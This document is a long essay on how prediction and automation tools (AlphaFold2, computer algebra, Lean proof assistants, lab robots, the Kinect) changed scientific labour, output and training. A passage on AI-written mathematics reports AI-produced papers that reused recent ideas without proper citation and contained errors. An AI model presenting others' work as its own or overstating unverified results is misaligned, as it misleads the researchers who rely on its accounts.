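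Computational biologists have tested prediction methods since 1994 in a contest called CASP, in which entrants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Until 2016 the winners' average accuracy rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold2 came close to 90, the score that assessors had long treated as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

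AlphaFold2 could replace the whole process from gene to atomic model for a biologist who only wanted to see a protein's overall fold. By July 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predictions, covering almost every known protein, so the biologist could look the fold up.

### Experiments after the release

Hill and Stein tested whether experimenters did less work once the predictions were available. They used the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before publishing a paper about it. They removed near-identical structures that one team had deposited together, structures from the Covid-19 virus and anything that was not a protein. That left 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and the first quarter of 2024. They left out later deposits because researchers can keep a deposit private for up to a year, which would have made the counts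 too low.

Researchers deposited structures at the same rate after July 2021 as before, or slightly faster. Papers reporting the structures also kept appearing at similar rates, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. For over 60% of deposits near the end of the period, researchers had collected the data after AlphaFold2's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

Hill and Stein found little sign that researchers had moved to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins researchers chose to solve fell by one point, a small change relative to the standard deviation of more than ten. They note, however, that another economist, Qian, found a shift away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes.

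With AlphaFold2, molecular replacement no longer needs a related protein whose structure has already been solved, because a predicted structure can supply the starting phases just as an experimental one can. Hill and Stein grouped crystal structures by how closely each protein's sequence matched that of its nearest solved relative.

| Match with nearest solved protein | Share using molecular replacement before July 2021 | Rise afterwards |
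|---|---|---|
| None | Just under 50% | 21 percentage points |
| Up to 33% | Over 70% | 12 points |
| More than 33% | About 90% or more | 5–7 points |

The rise was largest where crystallographers had lacked a starting structure, and their own records suggest that AlphaFold2 caused it. Before its release, over 98% of the starting structures they reported came from the Protein Data Bank. By early 2024, among crystallographers who used molecular replacement and reported a starting structure, more than half of those working on a protein without a close solved relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those working on a protein with one.

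Predicted structures made it easier to solve the phase problem, the last step in crystallography, but they did not produce a noticeable surge in experimental structures. One likely reason is that the bottleneck lies earlier. A prediction can't make a protein dissolve, stay intact or form a crystal, and a project that fails at those stages never reaches the phase problem.

### Higher output among users

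The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, reached an apparently different result. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 deposited 45% more structures than comparable structural biologists, covered 45% more distinct proteins, and deposited 49% more structures of previously unsolved proteins. Gains for whole laboratories ranged from 27% to 44%.

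If only a minority of researchers use a tool, their output can rise substantially while the total stays nearly flat. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 were linked to papers citing AlphaFold2. If AlphaFold2 raised the output of the researchers who deposited those structures by 45%, the total would be only about 7% higher than without the tool. Hill and Stein had no comparison group for the total, so they could easily have missed a rise that small amid normal variation.

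About 205 of every 1,000 structures deposited in 2024 were linked to AlphaFold2. Without a 45% boost, there would have been about 141 linked structures and about 936 structures in total. This may understate the effect, because people who use AlphaFold2 also deposit structures in papers that don't cite it. If users accounted for half of all deposits, the same boost would have raised the total by about 18%, which would be easier to detect.

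Some of the 45% is therefore probably not an effect of the tool. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched users with non-users on publication history, field and location, but they say they cannot establish strict causal links, because better-funded or more ambitious researchers may have adopted AlphaFold2 sooner. Their measure of adoption is also a problem, because they count someone as a user once that person cites AlphaFold2 or work building on it, and a structural biologist is most likely to do so when she has a new structure to publish.

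Mohnen and Gans compared proteins instead of people. For each of about 530,000 proteins, they measured how much of the chain AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence, and checked whether deposits of experimental structures rose more for the well-predicted ones. When the whole chain was predicted with high confidence, deposits rose by 41%, and additional structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Much of the growth came from structures that show a protein in a different shape or attached to another molecule, such as a drug. AlphaFold2 usually predicts a single shape for the protein alone, so these experiments provide information that its predictions lack.

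Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about research on unfamiliar proteins. The share of structures from unfamiliar protein families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. Sun and colleagues compared the whole field with its own past, whereas Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so the results need not match. But Sun and colleagues also found that the change was concentrated among well-predicted proteins, which is hard to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's finding on first structures. Both are recent working papers, and their disagreement is unresolved.

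### Research that uses the structures

Many biologists use protein structures without solving any themselves. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, but her team did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions drew the team's attention to Tmem81, a protein with no solved structure and no known role in reproduction. The team hypothesised that Tmem81 joins with two other sperm proteins to recognise Bouncer, and its later experiments supported the idea.

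To see how common this was, Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a database in which trained curators link papers to the proteins they are about. Only about 8% of its proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. Predictions added little for these proteins but often gave the first detailed picture of the rest. Hill and Stein compared the growth in papers about the two groups from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that reported structures.

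Research on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, and the increase reached 35% to 40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, though only about 2% of all the papers cited it. The estimated rise drops to 7% to 17% if a protein also counts as solved when one sharing at least 30% of its sequence has been solved.

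These percentages describe a shift in what researchers study, not growth in the total amount of research. If work on solved proteins fell by 10% and work on unsolved ones rose by 8%, work on unsolved proteins would rise by 20% relative to work on solved ones, with little or no extra work overall.

Early drug research showed no clear shift towards the newly predicted proteins. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether a compound acts on a given protein and found no significant change, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. The count also misses the many tests that companies keep secret. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists must first establish what a protein does in a disease. This is another case where speeding up an early step leaves a bottleneck in place.

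### Which scientists gained

*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) compared structural biologists with life scientists in other fields. The structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10% more citations, and their publications in high-impact journals rose by 4%. They also moved away from their earlier lines of research. Protein structure prediction seems to have changed what they worked on more than how much they produced.

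Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to successfully incorporate AlphaFold2 into their research, and the citation gap between the two groups widened. But Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that AlphaFold benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities. Both findings could be true, since the gap between universities can narrow while the gap between individual scientists grows.

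Yu also found that leading authors on protein structure papers had more years of experience on average after AlphaFold2's release. This may mean that fewer young researchers were getting the chance to lead projects, which would affect their training. But the average would also rise if experienced scientists from neighbouring fields began publishing structures, even if young researchers led as many projects as before.

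### Other explanations for the steady output

Structural biologists may have kept solving structures because that is what they know how to do. Hill and Stein raise this possibility, noting that many of these scientists have tenure and can choose their own work. Continued publication in leading journals is only partial evidence against it, because the journals rely on other structural biologists to judge the papers. Habit also does not explain why crystallographers adopted predictions so quickly for the proteins where they were most useful.

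Mistrust of the predictions is a more serious rival explanation. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, which found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. Berkeley Lab, which took part in such research, calls the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that still need experimental confirmation. Another draft of Hill and Stein's paper included a survey of structural biologists, which is quoted in *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay critical of the AI industry by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project. Asked whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation, 29% said never, 42% said usually not, and 6% said always or most of the time.

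Mohnen and Gans's results support the view that scientists run experiments mainly to answer questions that predictions can't, since the growth was strongest in structures showing new shapes and attached molecules. Demand for experiments would last longer in that case than if scientists ran them mainly to check predictions, because better predictions would need less checking. Experiments may not keep this advantage, though, as AlphaFold3, which DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs.

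Hill and Stein's count of deposits also covers a short period. It ends less than three years after the release, and a typical structure takes 11 months to go from data collection to deposit. The period is long enough to show that laboratories started new projects, but too short to show whether universities replaced retiring crystallographers or funders renewed their grants. The sequencing centres cut staff within about a year of switching machines, but they employed production teams for a single task. A professor's laboratory is likely to adjust more slowly.

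Prediction is therefore well established as a complement to experiment in one step, molecular replacement on proteins without close solved relatives. For experimental structural biology as a whole, complementarity is the most plausible interpretation of the first three years, and mistrust of predictions probably explains some of the continued demand for experiments.

### From structures to jobs

Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) presents Hill and Stein's findings as a promising sign for people worried about their jobs. But employment could fall even if the number of structures stays steady, because each structure may take less labour than before.

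The survey suggests that this may have happened. According to the same essay, the share of researchers' time spent on structure determination had fallen from 47% to 40%. If the numbers of researchers and structures stayed constant, the labour per structure fell by about 15%. The researchers' roles would then have changed without job losses, as they spent the time saved on other work. However, these figures are second-hand and come from a draft, and a laboratory could equally have used the saving to hire one fewer technician.

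In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli provides more direct evidence on staffing from academic laboratories that developed prediction methods and took part in CASP. In response to the first AlphaFold's success in 2018, laboratories led by generalists shrank and moved towards a broader mix of expertise, while those led by specialists grew and hired more computer scientists. Because these laboratories were AlphaFold's competitors, their staffing is a poor guide to what happened to crystallographers.

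### The people who built the predictor

In the summer of 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold group, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, had announced in June that he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic. Other team members moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind had launched. A DeepMind spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

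John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said the break-up was unsurprising because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed that test. Money may also have contributed, since AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and the decision to give it away had reportedly caused friction inside the company.

Nothing in the account suggests that these researchers struggled to find work. Machine-learning experts were in demand elsewhere, unlike sequencing technicians, whose skill at pouring gels had few other uses. Prediction work also continued outside DeepMind, where independent groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold3. Moult says several problems remain unsolved, including how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them.

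## Computer algebra, numerical software and proof assistants in mathematics

Mathematicians use computer algebra systems to manipulate symbols exactly, numerical software to calculate approximate values, and proof assistants to check each logical step of an argument. All three have changed how mathematicians work, but none has had an obvious effect on how many mathematicians universities employ.

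The software mostly took over tasks that mathematicians did themselves. Those tasks were only part of a professor's job, so universities could not cut positions simply by automating them. Mathematics is therefore a test of whether a tool can change a job substantially while the number of jobs depends on something else, in this case mainly teaching and public money.

### One equation, three programs

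A computer algebra system gives the positive solution of x² = 2 as √2 and keeps it exact in later calculations. If the user then asks it to expand (1 + √2)³, it returns 7 + 5√2 rather than a rounded decimal.

Numerical software computes decimal approximations. To find the square root of 2, for example, one common method starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.4167, 1.414216 and 1.41421356. Many equations in science have no exact solution that can be written as a formula, so scientists have to approximate the solution.

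A proof assistant can check the proof that √2 is not a fraction. The user supposes that √2 equals p/q in lowest terms, so p² = 2q². Then p is even and equals 2r for some r, which gives q² = 2r², so q is even too. This contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms. A textbook proof would include "so p is even" without justification, but the proof assistant accepts that step only if the user proves, or cites from a library, that a whole number with an even square is itself even.

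### From shared computers to laptops

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing Macsyma, an early computer algebra system, in 1968. It needed a large shared computer, and outside users logged in over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. In 1980 a group at the University of Waterloo started work on Maple, designed for smaller machines so that students could use it too. Mathematica, which Stephen Wolfram's company released in 1988, combined algebra with numerical calculation and graphics on a personal computer.

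Numerical software also became easier to use. In the 1970s American researchers published EISPACK and LINPACK, libraries of tested FORTRAN routines for matrix calculations, but users had to write FORTRAN programs to run them. Cleve Moler wrote the first version of MATLAB in the late 1970s so that his students could use the routines without writing FORTRAN. In MATLAB, solving a system of linear equations takes one command, `x = A\b`. A company began selling the program in 1984. Like the scientists who learned FORTRAN, mathematicians could now do work they might otherwise have passed to a programmer.

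### What mathematicians stopped doing by hand

Computer algebra saved the most labor on long symbolic calculations. In the nineteenth century the French astronomer Charles Delaunay spent about twenty years deriving and checking a formula for the moon's position. In 1970 three researchers repeated the derivation in about twenty hours of computer time and found only a few small errors in Delaunay's work. Nobody lost a job, because no observatory had employed staff to do such derivations.

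Thomas Hales used all three kinds of software on the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than about 74% of space, the density of a pyramid of cannonballs. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales recalls writing a Mathematica program in about 1993 to list the possible patterns of neighbouring balls. The same year he learned of interval arithmetic, a numerical method that replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. If x lies between 1.41 and 1.42, then x² lies between 1.988 and 2.017. Mathematicians can use such ranges to prove an inequality even though the computer rounds its numbers. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998.

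In that proof, Hales and Ferguson used the computer as a last resort, after doing as much as they could by hand. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) explain in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that, for a later version, the team gave the computer as much as possible and automated or dropped many laborious steps. Hales spent more of his time redesigning the argument. In 2007 he adopted another mathematician's way of dividing up space because it shortened the written proof, although it made the computer calculations longer.

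Software also made it practical to look for a pattern first and prove it afterwards, an approach called experimental mathematics. In 1995 David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe used a program to search for combinations of simple sums that matched π to many decimal places. It found

π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) · [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)]

where k runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first two terms already give 3.1414. Once they had the formula, the three could prove it with ordinary calculus. It lets a computer find a distant digit of π in base 16 without calculating the earlier ones, which few people had thought possible. By then the field had its own journal, *Experimental Mathematics*, which first appeared in 1992.

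These cases show which tasks changed, but not how much of an average mathematician's week those tasks used to take. The share was probably large in applied mathematics and small in the most abstract fields.

### The labour of checking proofs

Computer algebra and numerical software made existing tasks quicker, but proof assistants initially created more work than they saved. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales and Ferguson's proof to twelve referees, who gave up, exhausted, after years of work. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission, still not completely certified. While waiting, Hales launched Flyspeck, a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants.

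Flyspeck took an estimated 20 work years and produced about half a million lines of code, or roughly 100 lines per person per working day. Hales had worked full time on the original proof for less than five years, with Ferguson's help for part of that time, so checking the proof took at least twice as much labour as completing it. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant error in the proof.

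The Liquid Tensor Experiment began with a similar worry. Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician, had proved a theorem with Dustin Clausen that supports a new foundation for parts of geometry and analysis. Kevin Buzzard recounts in *What is the point of computers?* (2021) that Scholze suspected only the two of them had read the proof carefully. In December 2020 he publicly challenged others to check it by computer. A group using the proof assistant Lean finished checking it in July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022).

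The Equational Theories Project used Lean to explore questions whose answers the participants did not know. It studied rules for combining two things into one, such as addition or taking an average. If x∘y means the average of x and y, then x∘y = y∘x, because order makes no difference. Grouping does make a difference, since (0∘0)∘4 is 2 but 0∘(0∘4) is 1. The law x∘y = y∘x therefore does not imply the law (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z). Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that they settled whether the first law implies the second for every ordered pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, about 22 million questions in all.

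The table's figures for the Liquid Tensor Experiment come from *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023) by Commelin and Topaz, who led the project.

| | Flyspeck | Liquid Tensor Experiment | Equational Theories Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2003–2014 | December 2020–July 2022 | September 2024–April 2025 |
| People | 22 authors | About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists | More than 50 contributors, including 34 authors |
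| Starting point | A proof that referees could not fully certify | A proof that few people had read closely | A list of questions without proofs |
| Division of work | Groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh, plus independent contributors | Participants took parts of a shared plan | Volunteers claimed tasks online |

In all three projects, people could work on separate pieces because the software checked that the pieces fitted together. Flyspeck's Munich group verified the list of ball patterns, while a doctoral student, Alexey Solovyev, took charge of verifying about a thousand inequalities. The leaders of the Liquid Tensor Experiment stated the properties an object needed, so one person could use the object while another was still constructing it. According to Topos Institute (2022) slides on the project, contributors did not need to understand the big picture.

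The Equational Theories Project left much more of the mathematics to machines. A search through small multiplication tables answered more than 13 million questions in 165 hours of processor time. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs without step-by-step human guidance, found most of the proofs that one law implied another. People had to devise individual constructions for about two dozen of the remaining questions, and the hardest took several months.

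The project also needed maintainers to run it, whom Bolan and colleagues compare to the principal investigator and senior postdocs of a large experiment. The maintainers created tasks, helped newcomers, reviewed code and repaired the automated checks, which required both mathematical judgement and software engineering. They regretted having too few maintainers at the start, because early design mistakes became hard to undo. Mathematicians had rarely needed this kind of management structure when a typical collaboration had fewer than ten people.

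### Who was new to research

Flyspeck gave several people a route into research, and five doctoral theses, including Solovyev's, were directly related to it. The Liquid Tensor Experiment attracted people who already knew some advanced mathematics but were new to proof assistants. *A formal characterization of discrete condensed objects* (2024) grew out of its author's first formalisation project, which used definitions from the experiment. Clausen, the author's adviser, supported the decision to focus on formalised mathematics.

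The Equational Theories Project was the most open of the three. Its problems required only general familiarity with abstract algebra, and it accepted work from people without graduate training in mathematics and from mathematicians who had never used a proof assistant. Seven of its 34 authors list themselves as unaffiliated and two list a company, but these nine were not all new to research. Nicholas Carlini, one of the seven, is a well-known computer security researcher.

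Strangers could take part in the Equational Theories Project because Lean checked their proofs. In a traditional collaboration, co-authors have to trust each other or read each other's work, which becomes impractical with fifty people. Proof assistants made some research tasks accessible to more people, as computers did with inventory clerks' work in Autor and Thompson's study. But the clerks had paid jobs, whereas the project relied on volunteers, so a large increase in the number of people doing mathematics might not appear in employment statistics.

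Professional rewards were also small relative to the effort. Johan Commelin worried that he might spend two years verifying Scholze's theorem and other mathematicians would be unimpressed because they already believed it. Before starting, he asked Scholze to say publicly that the task was important, according to Quanta Magazine (2021).

Some of the new work has nevertheless become a recognised part of the field. By September 2022, Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contained about 99,000 theorems from 275 contributors (Brasca, 2022, *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*). *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) describes a course at Imperial College London in which mathematics students translate arguments they already know into Lean.

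### What determines the number of posts

If a mathematics department has to fill 6,000 course places a year and each lecturer can teach 200 students, it needs 30 lecturers. Software that lets each lecturer prove twice as many theorems doesn't change that number, because students and governments pay largely for teaching. In the employment formula, the software removes labour from research but almost none from teaching, which determines the department's size.

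The history of American doctorates is consistent with this. Universities awarded about 1,200 mathematics doctorates a year in the early 1970s, fewer than 800 in the mid-1980s and about 1,900 in the mid-2010s, according to the American Mathematical Society's annual surveys. The fall began before most mathematicians had access to computer algebra. It followed cuts in federal research support and the end of rapid university expansion around 1970, which left new graduates short of academic jobs. The number of doctorates recovered while Maple, Mathematica and MATLAB were spreading.

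That timing is strong evidence that the software didn't cause a collapse in employment, but it isn't evidence that the software caused the recovery. Foreign students accounted for much of the growth in doctorates, and statistics, finance and computing offered graduates more jobs outside universities. Some of those jobs probably depend on numerical software, so the tools may have indirectly increased the demand for mathematical training.

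The number of academic posts follows demand for teaching more closely than the number of doctorates does. Since the 1990s, American mathematics departments have added full-time posts mainly outside the tenure track, and many of these mostly involve teaching. If higher research productivity had driven hiring, departments would have had more reason to add research posts.

Public funding has more influence than the availability of tools on who can spend time on research. Hales announced Flyspeck in January 2003, but major work on formalising the written part of the proof began only in 2008, with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. Proof assistants already existed in 2003, but the project lacked paid time to use them.

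### Proofs written by AI

General-purpose AI models had a small part in the Equational Theories Project. Some participants hoped that publicly available language models would write many of the proofs, but conventional theorem provers were much better at it, and participants used the models mainly to write code for displaying results. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

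Less than a year later, in August 2026, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a paper of new proofs produced by an early version of its Astra model. The company said finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for an existing model, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure excludes the cost of training Astra and the time of the people who prepared the manuscripts with it. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without proper citation.

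In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Flyspeck, the project to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, had taken 20 work years. The two proofs differ in size and the later one had better software to build on, but some major results can now be formalised without a large team.

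On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

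The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Its own audit found these problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but after only one day it is weak evidence of how many errors remain. OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, and about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

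On those figures, about 216 of the 372 main results had no formal proof. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each one, that would take about nine work years, compared with about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing to produce all 372. Two weeks is only an assumption, and the Kepler referees needed far longer, but the comparison gives an idea of how far the bottleneck had moved from finding proofs to checking and understanding them.

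Formal proofs reduce this burden but don't eliminate it. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the theorem mathematicians care about. Hales and colleagues say that only a small part of this check needs specialist mathematical knowledge and that any trained user can do the rest. Someone must also establish whether the result is new and why it matters.

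Readability is a separate problem. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". This is one reader's reaction to one of 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI itself expects future releases to include better explanations and citations, and people had edited the account of one prominent result to make it readable.

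### Whether people will still pose and explain problems

Many mathematicians expect their work to shift towards choosing problems, interpreting answers and explaining them to others. The October release provides some support for this. Mathematicians can build little on a proof that nobody understands, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results. Working on a hard problem can also produce methods and questions more valuable than the answer, which is one of the concerns that Mint reports. On this view, proofs that are easier to produce complement human understanding, because each one gives people more to understand.

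Others think AI will take over those tasks too. Formalisation is a worrying precedent, because proof assistants created it as a new kind of work, students trained for it, and within a few years an AI model could do much of it. AI could also take over explanation if the unreadable papers reflect a lack of effort rather than a lasting limit of the technology. Even posing questions can be partly mechanical. The Equational Theories Project generated its 22 million questions by listing every law up to a certain length, though people decided the list was worth studying.

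The disagreement depends partly on what mathematics is for. A machine that chooses, proves and explains theorems could replace most of the work if the purpose is to produce correct theorems, but if the purpose is for people to understand mathematics, some people still have to learn it, however good the machine is. Even then, the need for students is more secure than the need for professors, because an AI system might teach as well as prove theorems. Automated teaching could therefore matter more for academic employment than automated research.

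The way mathematicians earn credit could also discourage them from specialising in questions. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao, an organiser of the Equational Theories Project, warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), he said that researchers may stop sharing promising directions. Two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes have accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. Whatever happened in that case, a mathematician who publishes a good question now risks losing the credit for answering it, and universities have traditionally hired and promoted people for their answers.

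## Skills, routine work and entry-level training after automation

Headcounts reveal little about the quality of the jobs that remain after automation. Evidence from laboratories counts against simple versions of the common claims that tools free researchers from routine work and lower the skill their jobs require. People also often claim that tools remove the tasks on which beginners learn. This is plausible, but most studies measure how many beginners find positions rather than what they learn.

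### What would count against each claim

Work is routine if a person follows much the same procedure each time, as when loading a gel or checking a spreadsheet for missing values. If a tool frees people from routine work, they should spend fewer hours a week on that work after the laboratory adopts the tool. Less routine work per sample does not guarantee fewer hours, because the laboratory may process more samples.

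If a tool lowers the skill a job requires, newcomers should need less training to do the job well. If employers ask for more training than before, that counts against the claim that the tool lowered the skill required. A tool can also make one task easier and leave the rest of the job as hard as before, just as a pocket calculator makes long division easy but not physics.

The claim about training is that tools take over work that used to teach beginners, so fewer of them become competent researchers. It would be wrong if laboratories took on as many beginners as before and those beginners became independent as quickly and did equally good work. The claim also partly conflicts with the claim that jobs need less skill, because losing the tasks that taught a skill does less harm if the job needs less of it.

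### Routine work around robots and data

Synthetic biologists redesign the DNA of living things to give them new functions, and some of their laboratories use robots for bench work. In *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour*, Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues (2023) used observation, interviews and a survey to study these scientists' daily work. They found that routine work persisted after automation. Scientists spent time checking, sharing and standardising data, and preparing, repairing and supervising the robots.

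The study describes two processes, according to the University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?* In "amplification", automation increases the time people spend on manual or mental tasks, whether new or old. In "diversification", the kinds of task change.

Routine hours can rise even when a robot works well. In a hypothetical laboratory, a scientist processes 20 samples a week by hand at 30 minutes each, which takes ten hours. A robot then handles 200 samples a week, and she spends five minutes loading each one and checking its data. Her routine work per sample has fallen by five sixths, but her weekly total has grown to nearly 17 hours. As in the employment formula, the result depends on how much output grows, and her routine hours rise if the number of samples grows more than sixfold.

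The study is good evidence that automation creates routine work as well as removing it. It is weaker evidence about the total amount of such work, because it covers one field and is most useful for showing how new tasks arise. Structural biologists, by contrast, may have spent less of their time determining structures after AlphaFold2. The effect probably depends on the kind of tool. Programmers seldom check a compiler's output line by line, but the Whitehead Institute's sequencing staff found that a robot that jams needs somebody nearby.

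Researchers can also miss out on credit for routine work. Universities judge performance by counting scientific outputs, which leaves out much of this work. A junior researcher who spends a month getting a robot to work may have no output from that month to list when she applies for her next job.

### Why routine work can need judgement

Written procedures leave out much of what technicians know, so their work looks simpler on paper than it is. The sociologists Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky studied laboratory technicians for *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994) and describe them as working between physical materials and the data that scientists use. Much of a technician's skill lies in preventing, noticing and fixing problems, and it comes from experience with particular instruments and samples.

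A procedure may require a technician to spin a tube of cells in a centrifuge and pour off the liquid. She also has to notice when the pellet at the bottom looks looser than usual, suspect that some cells have burst, and decide whether to repeat the step or discard the sample.

A robot can spin samples and pour gels, but a person still has to work out why samples fail. That takes knowledge that technicians used to gain by handling samples. Automating the easy steps can therefore raise the skill a job needs while making that skill harder to acquire. The Whitehead Institute's demand for sequencing technicians who can program fits the rise in required skill, but it isn't evidence of lost training, because technicians would not have learned programming from the manual work.

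### The Kinect and the skill of getting data

In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a $150 accessory that let people control video games by moving their bodies. Its depth sensor and software tracked movement in three dimensions. Motion-sensing engineers had spent years on the same problem. Some wrote their own software to infer depth from ordinary cameras, while others bought 3D cameras for $10,000 to $20,000 and then had to write code to clean up the images.

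A week after the Kinect launched, a Spanish student won a $2,000 prize for free software that connected it to other devices. Microsoft had at first threatened to involve the police but soon dropped its opposition. A novice could now collect motion data without specialist coding.

Because the field had not expected any of this, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) could treat it as a natural experiment in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*. They used papers from the four years on either side of the launch in the database of the IEEE, a professional society for engineers. They studied researchers who had already published on motion sensing and those who began to do so after the launch. They matched both groups with other engineers who had published at a similar rate, on a similar range of topics and with a similar number of co-authors before 2011. The estimated effect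 is the change in each group minus the change among its matches.

| | Already in motion sensing | Entered after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per person per year, before and after | 1.18, then 1.25 | 1.07, then 1.68 |
| The same for matched researchers | 1.21, then 1.15 | 1.09, then 1.02 |
| Estimated effect on papers | +9% | +65% |
| Estimated effect on number of different topics | +5% | +43% |
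| Estimated effect on new co-authors | +5% | +59% |

Motion-sensing specialists did not publish less after a toy automated a core part of their work. They also moved into new subjects, and the most specialised broadened the most. One specialist adapted their methods to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours. A researcher new to motion sensing, who had worked on sound waves, began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

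The Kinect lowered the skill needed for one task in motion-sensing research, and people without that skill entered the field. The share of authors new to the IEEE database who had a motion-sensing paper in their first year rose from 1.0% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014. But specialists still had plenty of work that used their other skills, so the evidence does not suggest that their job as a whole became less skilled.

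The estimate for newcomers is probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis identified newcomers by what they did after the launch, and people who start publishing on a new subject are likely to be having a productive few years anyway. The newcomers also published 36% more papers on subjects other than motion sensing. Furman and Teodoridis think this is because the tool helped all of the newcomers' work, but the increase is equally consistent with the group containing people who were already becoming more productive.

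The estimate for specialists avoids this problem, but its main sample contains only people who published both before and after the launch, so it would miss any specialist whom the Kinect drove out of research. The 9% is good evidence that specialists who kept publishing did well, but it doesn't show how many stopped. The low price may also have attracted some newcomers, although well-funded universities were among those that gained most.

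Academic researchers can choose what to do with the time a tool saves them, and Furman and Teodoridis think this freedom explains why automation did not harm the specialists. Technicians in a production team have much less of this freedom. The sequencing staff who lost their jobs in 2008 and 2009, for example, could not choose to move to another research topic.

### Junior researchers in AI-assisted science

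Doctoral students and other beginners often learn research by doing the laborious parts of somebody else's project. If AI does those parts, a project leader has less reason to take on a beginner.

The largest study of this, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to find papers that used AI methods, and it found about 311,000. Scientists counted as junior until they had led a project, and as established afterwards.

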